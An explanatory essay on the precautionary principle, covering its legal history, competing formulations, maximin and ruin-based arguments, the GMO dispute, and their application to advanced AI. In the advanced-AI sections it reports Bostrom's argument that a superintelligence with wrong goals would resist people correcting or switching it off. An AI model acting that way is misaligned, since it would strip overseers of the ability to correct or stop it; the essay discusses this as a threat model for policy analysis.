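# The precautionary principle for irreversible and possibly catastrophic technologies, and its application to advanced AI

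## What the precautionary principle says

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which a threat of serious harm justifies protective measures before scientists have established the harm. Legislators have written versions of it into environmental treaties, food law and the licensing of pesticides and medicines, and it is usually summarized as "better safe than sorry". Much of its appeal comes from cases that went badly, in which regulators often treated missing proof as a reason not to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos. By the time its link with lung disease was proved, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. But the slogan is too vague for a regulator to apply without knowing how bad a threatened harm must be, how much evidence is enough and what to do then. The best-known formulations differ on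 all three.

### From Germany to the North Sea

The English phrase translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means foresight or making provision in advance. German lawyers and lawmakers took up the word in the 1970s, when damaged forests and polluted seas worried the public and nobody could yet prove which substances were responsible. The philosopher Hans Jonas gave the idea an ethical basis in 1979. German statutes made precaution a duty for particular people. For instance, the Umweltbundesamt, Germany's environment agency, explains that section 5 of the Federal Immission Control Act requires operators of plants that need a permit to take precautions against harmful environmental effects. *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle* (Eyres, 2020) dates the principle's formal introduction to a 1984 federal government report to the Bundestag.

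The countries around the North Sea then adopted the principle. In 1987 their ministers declared that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link". Both declarations appear in an annex to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). The second version requires much less evidence than the first, but it covers a narrower class of substances, those that are persistent, toxic and liable to build up in living things. Most later versions differ in roughly the same way, relaxing one part of the rule and tightening another.

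### Four formulations

Four texts recur in discussions of the principle, and they differ in official status. The oldest, the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982), is a non-binding resolution that passed by 111 votes to one (the United States), with 18 abstentions. Governments adopted the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* in 1992, and negotiators put wording close to its Principle 15 into that year's climate and biodiversity treaties. The *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) is a statement from a private meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, philosophers and activists, held that January at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network convened the meeting and published the statement. The European Commission's communication of 2000 is guidance on how the Commission, the EU's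 executive body, intends to use the principle, which appears in the EU's founding treaty without a definition.

In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson proposed a way to compare versions of the precautionary principle, arguing that they all share a core structure with three parts. Turner and Hartzell (2004) start from this structure in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. The damage condition specifies the harmful effect. The knowledge condition specifies how much must be known about the causal link between the activity and that effect. The remedy specifies what must happen when both conditions hold. Changing any of these parts produces a different principle.

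| Text | Damage condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly, 1982, paragraph 11(a) | Irreversible damage to nature | The damage is likely | Avoid the activity |
| UN General Assembly, 1982, paragraph 11(b) | A significant risk to nature | The activity is likely to pose that risk, even if its adverse effects remain unclear | Exhaustive examination first; proponents show that benefits outweigh potential damage; no activity while its potential adverse effects are not fully understood |
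| United Nations, 1992, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible environmental damage | A threat, without full scientific certainty | No use of uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Science and Environmental Health Network, 1998 | Any harm to human health or the environment | A threat, with some causes and effects not fully established | Precautionary measures; the proponent carries the burden of proof |
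| European Commission, 2000 | Dangerous effects on the environment or on health, out of line with the chosen level of protection | Reasonable grounds for concern after a scientific evaluation that leaves the risk uncertain | Proportionate, reviewable measures, from a research programme to a total ban; sometimes no measure at all |

The Charter's flat prohibition, in 11(a), covers only activities *likely* to cause irreversible damage, an odd limit that matters for any technology with a small chance of a permanent disaster. An activity with, say, one chance in fifty of causing such damage would probably fall under 11(b) instead, which requires the proponent to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. This balancing test leaves room for activities that carry some danger. But 11(b) also contains the rule that gave the Charter its reputation, that where potential adverse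 effects "are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed".

Principle 15 is much more modest. It says that states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective protective measures, and it applies to states only "according to their capabilities". It also refers to a precautionary *approach*. The United States has resisted the word "principle" in such negotiations because courts can enforce a legal principle. Turner and Hartzell, following the philosopher Carl Cranor, point out that a government can take no precautions at all and still comply with Principle 15, so long as it gives some other reason for its inaction, such as expense.

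The Wingspread group dropped the requirement that the threatened harm be serious and wrote that precautionary measures "should be taken". Turner and Hartzell object that the passive voice hides who must take these measures and who must pay for them. They add that "precautionary measure" can mean at least four things: abstaining from the activity, making the harm less probable, making it smaller, or arranging in advance to repair it afterwards. A company that sets up a compensation fund and a company that cancels its product have both taken a precaution. Turner and Hartzell tried several repairs to the Wingspread wording and concluded that each one that made it more precise also made it less plausible. This is a fair criticism of Wingspread, whose signatories wanted a rule for "all human endeavors", but a weaker objection to the other texts, whose drafters had narrower aims.

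The European Commission wrote for officials who would have to defend their decisions in court and before the World Trade Organization, and its text is the most careful of the four. Before invoking the principle, officials must identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the available science as completely as possible. They should take due account of a minority scientific view if its holders are credible. Their response must be proportionate, consistent with measures in similar fields, based on an examination of costs and benefits, broadly defined, and open to revision as knowledge grows. The damage condition, by contrast, is openly political, since decision-makers judge how much risk their society will accept. The Commission also wanted to show trading partners that European food rules were not "disguised protectionism", and its claim that precaution had become a general principle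 of international law reads more like a negotiating position than a neutral finding.

### Weak and strong versions

Commentators usually sort these texts into weak and strong versions of the principle. A weak version holds that uncertainty does not justify inaction. It rules out only that argument and leaves the decision to ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and whoever wants the precaution normally still has to make the case for it. Principle 15 is the standard example. A strong version holds that an activity which may cause serious harm must not go ahead until someone has shown it to be safe. The last sentence of the Charter's 11(b) is an example, and most readers also classify Wingspread as strong because of its sentence on the burden of proof.

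The table shows that weak and strong rules differ in more than degree. While the risks of an activity are unknown, a weak rule lets it continue and a strong rule stops it. This default matters more in practice than how the rule describes the harm, because the risks may remain unknown for a long time, possibly for the whole period in which a decision could make a difference.

In 2002, the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the principle, from weakest to strongest. The first only allows regulation under uncertainty. The second requires a margin of safety below the level at which anyone has observed harm. The third requires the best available technology unless the activity's proponent shows that it poses no appreciable risk, and the fourth prohibits the activity without that showing.

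A strong version of the precautionary principle already operates in a large part of ordinary law. In Europe, as the European Commission notes, drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before they reach the market. Legislators treat these substances as hazardous until the manufacturer has done the scientific work to show otherwise. Until the health risk can be evaluated well enough, the authorities may permit use only for tests. Critics say that the strong version, taken literally, forbids everything, and perhaps it does if "safe" means free of all risk. But medicines still reach patients under these rules, because regulators have said what counts as sufficient evidence and companies can produce it in trials small enough that a failure is survivable. Whether a strong rule would work similarly for a given new technology depends on whether both conditions hold.

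### A rule of decision, of procedure, or of proof

People who agree on the wording may still disagree about what sort of rule it is. On one reading it is a decision rule, which uses the facts of a case to select an option. The philosopher David Resnik's version, for example, is to take reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. More formal versions borrow a rule from decision theory, such as maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The economist Alan Randall stated the general form, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, using three thresholds. If the threat from an activity is graver than *T*, and the evidence for that threat is better than *E*, the remedy has to go beyond *R*. The letters correspond to Manson's slots, but each can be set at different levels. Randall would also accept less evidence and a smaller threat as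 justification for a precaution that is likely to yield new evidence about the threat, such as a staged trial.

On another reading, the principle governs how people decide but not what they decide. Principle 15 fits this reading well as a rule about which arguments are admissible. So does the Wingspread requirement that the process be "open, informed and democratic" and examine all the alternatives, including "no action". Joel Tickner, who attended the Wingspread meeting, later built a six-step assessment along these lines. It starts by scoping the problem and identifying who is affected, then allocates responsibility, examines impacts and alternatives, and selects a measure only at the end. The objection to this procedural reading is that it can make the principle indistinguishable from good administration in general.

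The remaining reading concerns who must prove what. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof means that the developer has to meet some threshold of evidence for safety, where before the opponent had to meet some threshold for harm. It describes as a misconception the view, sometimes held by critics, that the developer must prove safety with absolute certainty. How much the developer has to show depends on where the threshold is set. The burden also affects how much is learned about a product, because a company has a motive to study its product if it must show safety, but a motive not to if it may sell until someone else shows danger. In the EU, outside medicines, pesticides and food additives, consumers or their associations mostly still have to demonstrate the danger, and officials may shift the burden to the producer only case by case, according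 to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, the official summary of the communication.

A state could adopt one of these readings without another. It could put the burden of proof on developers and still decide by ordinary cost-benefit analysis once it has the evidence, or it could adopt a very cautious decision rule and leave all the research to its own agencies.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

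In everyday speech, "risk" covers any chance of harm. Decision theorists use it more narrowly and, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, usually distinguish it from uncertainty and ignorance. Under *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them, as a life insurer can with mortality tables. Under *uncertainty*, they can list the outcomes but have no probabilities, or only partial and imprecise ones. Under *ignorance*, they don't know all the possible outcomes.

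The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates uncertainty with a dying lake. Nobody fully understands why it is dying. One group of scientists thinks adding iron acetate will save it, another expects it to recover by itself, and a third thinks it will die whatever anyone does. The possible outcomes are clear, but there is no sensible way to work out how probable each is. If someone added the iron acetate and it killed something that none of the three groups had thought about, they would have been acting in ignorance. The European Environment Agency calls ignorance "the source of inevitable surprises" and considers some of it virtually certain in any risk assessment, however sophisticated.

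Precautionary rules are mainly for the second and third situations, because when good probabilities exist, standard cost-benefit analysis can use them. Real cases seldom fit one category exactly. People facing a new technology usually have a rough sense that one outcome is more likely than another, but can't justify a specific probability for either. The philosopher Daniel Steel therefore argues against equating "scientific uncertainty" in the official texts with what decision theorists call uncertainty, a complete absence of probabilities.

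Safety margins are related to the precautionary principle and easily confused with it. Toxicologists commonly set a limit for humans by dividing the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100. The European Commission treats this as caution within the scientific assessment. It reserves the precautionary principle for the decision that follows when there is too little data to apply such a margin, for example because no acceptable dose has been measured.

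### What counts as irreversible

None of the four texts defines "irreversible", although much depends on the word in two of them. In the strictest sense, an outcome is irreversible if nobody could undo it by any means, as with the extinction of a species. In a practical sense, it is irreversible if undoing it would cost so much or take so long that the repair would be worthless to the people affected, as with a poisoned aquifer that clears in four hundred years. The practical sense is more useful for policy, and it is what most people mean when they call a technology irreversible. In a trivial sense, every act is irreversible because nobody can return to the moment before it, so a rule based on this sense would apply to everything people do.

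Irreversible harm need not be large. In a dispute over growth hormones in meat, the World Trade Organization's appeal body gave "life-terminating" damage to health as its example of irreversible harm, so a single death qualifies. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration covers serious *or* irreversible damage, so read literally, a small permanent loss would be enough to trigger it. People worry most about harms that are both permanent and large. The most extreme of these is ruin, a loss that leaves no chance of recovery, such as human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation.

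It also matters what cannot be undone. It may be the damage itself, or it may be the spread of the technology, since a government can ban a chemical and stop its production, but chemists will still know how to make it. It may also be the loss of the chance to prevent a harm that has not yet occurred. The European Commission had this last kind in mind when it observed that people can reduce a risk with long-delayed effects only at the time of exposure, "that is to say immediately".

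### Recklessness and negligence

Recklessness is a charge against people, whereas precautionary rules apply to activities. Its most influential definition in American law comes from the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal law that the American Law Institute, a body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers, completed in 1962. Under section 2.02, a person acts recklessly if he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and what the actor knew. A negligent person creates the same sort of risk but fails to notice it when he should have. A driver who sees a red light and accelerates is reckless, while one who misses it because he is looking at his phone may be only negligent.

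This definition covers only unjustifiable risks. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die knowingly takes a substantial risk, but is not reckless, because the purpose justifies it and the patient has agreed. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "substantial", and lawyers generally accept that a small probability can be substantial if the harm is grave and the reason for taking the risk is poor. So someone may break a strong precautionary rule without being reckless, for example by releasing a product that is very probably harmless before the proof is complete. A person may also be reckless where no precautionary rule exists.

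The definition fits uncertainty reasonably well, since a person can knowingly disregard a danger he cannot quantify. It fits ignorance badly, because nobody can consciously disregard a hazard no one has thought of. However, a person can know that such hazards are common in his field and go ahead without looking for them.

### Advanced AI

Advanced AI is a loose term for systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work, increasingly without step-by-step human direction. Superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Alignment means making a system's goals and behaviour match what its makers or users intend. This is difficult because developers do not write the behaviour line by line. They train a system on data and feedback and then test it, and the tests can miss a mismatch. The best-known argument that building superintelligence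 could be irreversible comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). He argues that a system with the wrong goals would have a reason to prevent people from correcting it or switching it off, since either would interfere with those goals, and that it might succeed if it were much more capable than they are. That would be irreversible in the strict sense, and possibly ruin. Other arguments do not depend on such a conflict. Once a developer has published a model's files, nobody can recall all the copies, and a society that has handed much of its work to AI systems may find it too difficult to take the work back. Skeptics expect mistakes to show up early, in weaker systems that developers can still retrain or withdraw. The disagreement affects which of Manson's slots an AI rule has to fill most carefully, and researchers and legislators have proposed precautionary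 rules for AI that fill them in quite different ways.

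## The case for ruling out the worst outcome

A strict precautionary rule stops activities that could end in disaster, even though most of them probably wouldn't. There are two strong arguments for doing this in certain cases. In "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006), Stephen Gardiner, a philosopher who works mainly on climate change, set out when people should choose by the worst case alone. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former trader known for his books on rare events, made the other argument with four co-authors in 2014. It concerns losses that allow no recovery, and it depends more on arithmetic and less on people's values than Gardiner's does.

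### Maximin

Gardiner's argument starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes Gardiner's illustration of it in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | $100 | Being shot |
| Option B | $50 | A slap on the wrist |

Maximin selects B because its worst outcome is a slap on the wrist, which is better than a bullet. To apply the rule, a person only has to list the possible outcomes and rank them. He doesn't need to know how likely each one is, or even how much worse one is than another, and with a new technology he often knows neither.

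But maximin is easy to apply only because it ignores everything except each option's worst outcome. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option that yields 7 or 6, depending on the circumstances, with one that yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, which gives up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. It would do so even if the chance of that loss were only one in a hundred.

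The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, turned this weakness into the standard objection. He was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue that a just society gives priority to its worst-off members. Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker choosing between a tedious, badly paid job in New York and an interesting, well-paid one in Chicago, which he would have to fly to the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin tells him to stay, however unlikely a crash is and however much he wants the better job. By the same reasoning, nobody could cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

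Harsanyi thought the underlying fault of maximin was that it makes people's behaviour depend entirely on very unlikely events, however small their probability. He preferred to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total.

### Gardiner's conditions

Rawls had never claimed that maximin was a good rule in general. He called it an "unusual rule" and thought it plausible only where three features of a situation come together. Gardiner took over these features, added a fourth, and argued that precaution is justified when all four hold:

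1. Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. The people deciding care relatively little for what they might gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that those people cannot accept.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

These conditions exclude Harsanyi's counterexamples. The traveller's case fails two of them, because airlines' long accident records let him find out roughly how likely a crash is, and he cares a great deal about the better job. The street and bridge examples fail for the same reasons. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gardiner's own everyday example is insurance, where a householder pays a modest premium to protect himself against a loss he could not bear.

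Harsanyi also argued that maximin, though it sometimes gives reasonable advice, does so only where expected utility would recommend much the same thing. If he is right, Gardiner's conditions only identify cases in which Gardiner's principle is unnecessary. Some simple algebra partly supports Harsanyi. Suppose the risky option brings a gain *g* over the cautious one if all goes well and a loss *L* if it goes badly, and that the probability of its going badly is *p*. Expected utility favours caution when *pL* is greater than (1−*p*)*g*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g*+*L*). If the loss is a thousand times the gain, expected utility favours caution whenever *p* is above about 0.1%.

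So the two rules agree when Gardiner's conditions hold. But in these cases nobody has to know *p* precisely. They only need to know that it isn't minuscule, which the demand for realistic outcomes more or less ensures. The advantage of Gardiner's principle is that it lets people reach the decision without inventing a number. This relies heavily on there being little to gain. If the loss is only twice as large as the gain, the threshold rises to one third, and the decision depends mainly on whether *p* is 5% or 50%.

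Followers of Harsanyi can reply that people always have some probability in mind, even if it is only a hunch. Sunstein answers with an example from the social theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could probably be persuaded to estimate the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the estimate. Treating all the outcomes as equally likely does not help either. Sunstein considers this arbitrary because, by assumption, there is no more reason to believe the outcomes are equally likely than to believe anything else about their probabilities.

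A harder problem is that knowledge of probabilities comes in degrees. Experts may agree only that a disaster has a chance of somewhere between 1% and 10%. Gardiner's first condition doesn't specify whether this counts as a reliable probability, which determines whether they use the probabilities or ignore them. Harsanyi's complaint about neglected probabilities therefore applies again in borderline cases. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) offers a way around this by basing precaution on an aversion to risk itself instead of an aversion to unknown probabilities. A person with this attitude may give bad outcomes extra weight even when he knows how likely they are, without considering only those outcomes. The philosophical reply *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions about precaution and argues that a handful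 of practices from navigation, taken together, do so better.

### Whether there is little to gain from advanced AI

Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met his conditions. Sunstein objects that a principle limited to cases with little to gain is close to trivial. A society should certainly pay a dollar to remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe, but removing the threats that people argue about would cost far more. Deep cuts in greenhouse gases would raise energy prices and probably increase poverty and unemployment.

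Gardiner (2010) replies in *Ethics and climate change* that a large sum of money can still be a small loss. If people could avoid catastrophic climate change and guarantee everyone a decent life by waiting two more years for purely luxury goods, the cost in dollars might be enormous, but many people would care little about it compared with what they had avoided. Gardiner concludes that much depends on which alternatives are available, and that working out what counts as caring little is a substantial task for ethics. This answers the charge of triviality, but it also means that nobody can apply his principle without first settling what the restraint would consist of and who would bear the burden.

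For superintelligence, some of the conditions are easy to judge. There are no earlier cases from which to calculate a probability, and human extinction is an unacceptable outcome if anything is. Whether the threat is realistic depends on evidence that experts dispute. The little-to-gain condition is the hardest to meet. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". If even part of this is right, someone with an illness that a more capable system might help cure would lose much more than luxuries without it. The condition fails if restraint means giving up advanced AI permanently.

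A narrower restraint does better. A rule could stop work on superintelligence for ten years but leave people free to use existing systems and to build specialized ones, for drug research for instance. The loss would then be the difference between what these systems deliver in that decade and what superintelligence would have delivered. This might still be large, particularly for people who die in the meantime, but it is much smaller than the value of advanced AI as a whole. However, Gardiner's cautious option has to guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a country that stops while others continue guarantees very little.

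The economist Jonathan Aldred, as described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reads the condition differently, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Extinction would then meet the condition, however much AI could do for medicine. But on this reading the condition adds little to the requirement that the worst case be unacceptable, and it does not explain why death doesn't also qualify for Harsanyi's traveller, who sensibly accepts a small chance of it in return for a better job.

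Another rule, minimax regret, counts forgone gains. It compares each outcome with the best that any option would have achieved in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Hansson's example of a dying lake shows that this rule can conflict with maximin. He counts the death of the lake as −12 and the harm that the treatment, iron acetate, does to animals drinking from the lake as −5. Maximin favors leaving the lake alone, because it might die even if treated, and the two harms would total −17. Under minimax regret, the lake should be treated, because the largest shortfall is 5 with treatment and 7 without it.

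Minimax regret still favours holding back on superintelligence if extinction would be a greater loss than the forgone benefits and if holding back is itself safe. These conditions are much easier to meet than Gardiner's. However, the rule requires numerical values for outcomes that are hard to value. It also ignores probabilities, as maximin does, so Harsanyi's traveller would still stay in New York under this rule.

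### Losses that end the game

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) give a different reason for treating extinction as a special case in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. They distinguish local harm, which stays where it occurs, from systemic harm, which spreads. One car crash doesn't normally cause crashes in other cities, so a country's total hardly changes from year to year, and insurers can predict it from past data. An epidemic or a banking panic spreads from one victim to the next. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had become so dependent on each other that a local shock could bring down the rest, and the stable figures from the preceding decades did not show this risk.

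In statistical terms, this distinction is about how large the biggest event can be compared with the total. No one weighs as much as ten average adults, but one person can own more than the poorest two billion put together. Statisticians say weight has thin tails and wealth has fat tails. When harms have fat tails, a single event may do more damage than all the others combined, and records that don't yet include such an event make the activity look safer than it is.

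Taleb and colleagues want to apply the precautionary principle only where harm is systemic and could end in ruin. They leave other risks, including most accidents and small-scale nuclear power, to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Where the principle applies, they say nobody should take an action without "scientific near-certainty about its safety", and the people proposing it have to supply the proof.

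Averages can be badly misleading when a loss leaves no chance to recover. Consider a bet with a 98% chance of a 10% gain and a 2% chance of losing everything the gambler has. The average gain is 7.8% a round. If thousands of gamblers each stake their whole fortune on it for 35 rounds, their average wealth grows about fourteenfold, but slightly more than half of them have nothing left. The average is high only because the survivors have become very rich. A casino or a tax office could reasonably go by that average because it deals with many gamblers, but humanity is in the position of a single gambler and has no one else's winnings to make up for its ruin.

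If each round of a gamble carries an independent chance *p* of ruin, a gambler has a 1−*p* chance of surviving one round and a (1−*p*)^*n* chance of surviving *n* rounds. The chance of ruin within *n* rounds is therefore 1−(1−*p*)^*n*. If a technology carries an independent 2% chance of ruin per release, the chance of ruin is about 51% after 35 releases.

| Chance of ruin per release | After 10 releases | After 35 releases | After 100 releases |
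|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 51% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

For any fixed *p* above zero, the total risk approaches certainty as the number of releases grows. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". They argue that the reasoning that makes one risk look acceptable as a one-off will make the next one look acceptable too. This is a good point about habits of decision-making, since a company that accepts a 2% risk this year because it is only 2% has no obvious reason to refuse the same risk next year.

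Read and Burnham argue in *Risky Business* that doubt about the science is a reason for more caution, a conclusion many people find surprising. Their example is climate change. Because the models are uncertain, warming may be milder than scientists expect, as skeptics say, but it may equally be worse. When the range of possible outcomes widens in both directions, the chance of ruin normally rises, and a greater chance of a mild outcome does not make up for that.

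### What the arithmetic assumes

The formula is correct, but it assumes that *p* stays the same and that the releases are independent. Neither has to be true. Suppose the first release carries a 2% risk and engineers learn enough from each release to halve the risk of the next. Then the total chance of ruin never reaches 4%, however many releases follow. But *p* might also rise as a technology becomes more powerful, in which case the table understates the risk.

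Whether the risks are independent matters just as much. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a technology's first release would be fatal, and a 98% chance that the technology is harmless. The total risk from 35 releases is still 2%, because the first release carries all of it. Most real cases lie between this and 35 independent risks, since releases of the same technology usually share many of the same dangers.

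This affects how much people can learn from having survived. Taleb and colleagues compare appeals to a good record with praising Russian roulette because nobody has died yet. They are mostly right, but a good record is some evidence of safety. Suppose people initially think a technology is equally likely to carry a 2% risk per release or no risk at all. Surviving 35 releases should lower their confidence that it is dangerous from 50% to about 33%, which is still far from the near-certainty of safety that the strict rule requires.

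The claim that ruin does infinite harm is a more doubtful part of the argument. Taleb and colleagues reason that the harm extends to all future times, and that any nonzero probability multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh it. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) is broadly sympathetic to treating shared dangers such as asteroids and global wars differently from individual ones, but he is skeptical of arguments from the burden of proof, which he thinks resemble a bet with only one side. One reader who commented on his post objected that the benefits might be unbounded too, and another that humanity's future is finite, so losing it would be a finite loss.

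If any chance of ruin makes an option infinitely bad, there is also no way to choose between options, because every option carries some chance of ruin. Even a ban on a technology has a tiny chance of contributing to it, perhaps by leaving people without a defence against a pandemic. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by treating some risks as having "practically" zero probability, on the grounds that the Earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But this sets a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that any non-zero probability is decisive.

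It would be better to set the threshold openly. In *The risk of climate ruin*, Bettis, Dietz and Silver (2016) propose that governments decide how large a risk of the worst climate outcome they will accept, as insurance companies do with their own solvency. They conclude that the world is running a higher risk with its climate than insurers run with their solvency. The comparison is useful, but an insurer's standard is probably too lax for a whole civilization, because other firms can take over a failed insurer's customers and nobody could take over for humanity. EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in two hundred. A firm exposed to this risk every year would have a 39% chance of failing within a century.

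### The dispute over genetically modified crops

Taleb and colleagues chose genetically modified organisms (GMOs) as their main example, and the choice drew most of the criticism. They argue that modified plants can cross with wild relatives, that nobody can then separate the two, and that the effects may spread through whole ecosystems. They also argue that an unnoticed harm to health would reach nearly everyone, because by 2014 almost 90% of the corn and 94% of the soybeans grown in the United States were genetically modified. They add that planting a single variety over huge areas leaves farmers vulnerable to a single disease, as the Irish were with their potatoes in the 1840s.

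They answer the point that people have been altering crops for thousands of years by arguing that breeders did it slowly, so a harmful variety tended to die out locally before it could spread. Engineers who put a fish gene into a tomato skip this long trial, and companies can have the result growing on several continents within a few years. They also reject the argument that modified crops will prevent famine, comparing it to advising the poor to escape poverty by playing Russian roulette. They blame hunger on bad economic and agricultural policy, and say the United States could feed more people by burning less of its corn as ethanol.

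The Parrott Lab, a plant genetics laboratory at the University of Georgia, disputed the scenario in which one modified crop takes over world agriculture and then succumbs to disease. It argued that no crop variety grows everywhere, because each has to suit the local temperature, soil and day length, and adapting a plant to a region takes many more genes than have ever been known to move between crops. Few if any plant diseases occur everywhere either. If a plant capable of all this were possible, conventional breeders could produce it too. Genetic Literacy Project's *Nassim Taleb’s Precautionary Principle nonsense and warped “GMO” pseudo-category* (2015), published on a site that campaigns for biotechnology, objects that "GMO" isn't a meaningful class. A gene for drought tolerance and a gene for making an insecticide have little in common except the method used to insert them.

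Taleb and colleagues expected objections from biologists and had a reply ready. Nobody asks an expert on roulette whether he is a carpenter, they wrote, because knowing how to build the wheel doesn't help anyone understand long sequences of bets. Gelman liked the line, but one of his readers pointed out that carpentry becomes relevant when people want to know whether the wheel is fair. Likewise, probability theory shows what happens if *p* is greater than zero and the bet continues, but it can't show that *p* is greater than zero for a particular plant. That requires knowing whether a route to global ruin exists, and biologists study such routes.

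Taleb and colleagues believe they can largely avoid this question by asking only whether a harm could spread. They argue that scientists can establish this from how closely the parts of a system are connected, without identifying any specific danger. But many things spread, and the paper is not consistent about which of them count. It exempts antibiotics as long as their use stays local, yet resistant bacteria travel with their hosts, and the paper's appendix lists resistance among the unintended effects of antibiotics. It accepts nuclear power in small quantities but not in large ones, and leaves the boundary for later analysis. The most damaging criticism seems to come from one of Gelman's readers, who complained that the paper never clearly defines "systemic", although its whole argument depends on the term. The distinction between local and systemic harm is sound, but an official who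 had to apply it would find that many technologies fall in between.

The argument still had some influence in court. Read and Burnham report that the Supreme Court of the Philippines relied on the precautionary principle when it ruled against genetically modified crops, and that defenders of the ruling cited the work of Taleb's group. The December 2015 ruling concerned field trials of an insect-resistant eggplant, and the court set it aside the next year because the trials had already ended. Sunstein writes that genetically modified crops and nuclear power now "look badly out of date" as examples of technologies that call for worst-case reasoning. Taleb's group would answer that a few decades without ruin prove little. That is a fair point, but the lack of a plausible biological mechanism for ruin is stronger evidence against their argument than the good record is.

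### Ruin and advanced AI

Advanced AI fits some parts of the ruin argument better than crops do. Developers can quickly copy a model onto any number of machines, while soil and climate limit where a crop can spread. A flaw in a widely used model would appear in every copy at once. Bostrom's argument that a system with the wrong goals would resist correction also provides a proposed mechanism that people can examine and criticize.

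The repeated-bet formula applies less neatly to AI, because the risks from successive models are neither independent nor equal. Developers learn from each model, which lowers the risk of the next, while growing capability may raise it. In the case that worries Bostrom, a single release could cause extinction, and a 2% chance of that would be alarming even without repetition. The formula is more useful for showing how competition adds to the risk. The number of releases includes every developer's, so if ten companies each accept a 2% risk once, and the risks are independent, they expose everyone to a combined risk of about 18%.

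Read himself recognizes a limit to the principle that may matter a great deal for AI. In *Uncertainty the philosophical problem of our time*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine, he warns against applying it too readily when people have "no alternative but to risk ruin one way or another". Some supporters of rapid development believe humanity is in this position, because advanced AI might help prevent an otherwise fatal pandemic or war. If they are right, neither building it nor holding back rules out the worst outcome, and people still have to compare the two risks, with very poor information about both.

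## The heightened responsibility of those who create something irreversible

Gardiner and Taleb ask what anyone should choose when the worst outcome is unacceptable. A different argument holds that those who create something irreversible owe more than ordinary prudence to everyone it may affect. Some people call this hyper-responsibility, but that is not an established term in ethics, and psychologists use it for the exaggerated sense of duty that often accompanies obsessive-compulsive disorder. Neither Hans Jonas, who supplied most of the theory behind the view, nor Olle Häggström, who has made a similar case against today's AI companies, uses the word.

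A stricter standard is justified because ordinary prudence relies heavily on what people can do after something has gone wrong. A careful carmaker tests its cars, but it also keeps records so it can recall them and buys insurance so it can compensate anyone they injure. If a mistake could kill everyone, recalls and compensation are useless, so all the care has to come beforehand.

### Why greater power brings greater duty

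In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1973) argues that earlier moral philosophers assumed the effects of human action did not reach far. Their rules, such as loving one's neighbour, were for people who lived at the same time and dealt with each other. People assumed that ploughing and sailing did no lasting harm to the earth or the sea. So nobody held a person responsible for the distant, unintended effects of a careful and well-meant act, and people needed no scientific knowledge to behave well.

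Jonas thinks modern technology has made these assumptions false. People can now damage the whole biosphere. Much of the damage is irreversible, and it accumulates, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier uses of technology have changed, where experience is a poor guide. He concludes that people have a duty to learn enough about the consequences of their actions to match their power to act. They cannot fully do so, because their ability to make things exceeds their ability to predict the effects. Jonas says this ignorance is itself "a reason for responsible restraint".

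Jonas's standard is stricter than the Model Penal Code's test of recklessness, which requires awareness of the risk. He would not accept ignorance as an excuse from someone who knew that their work could permanently change the world in ways they could not foresee.

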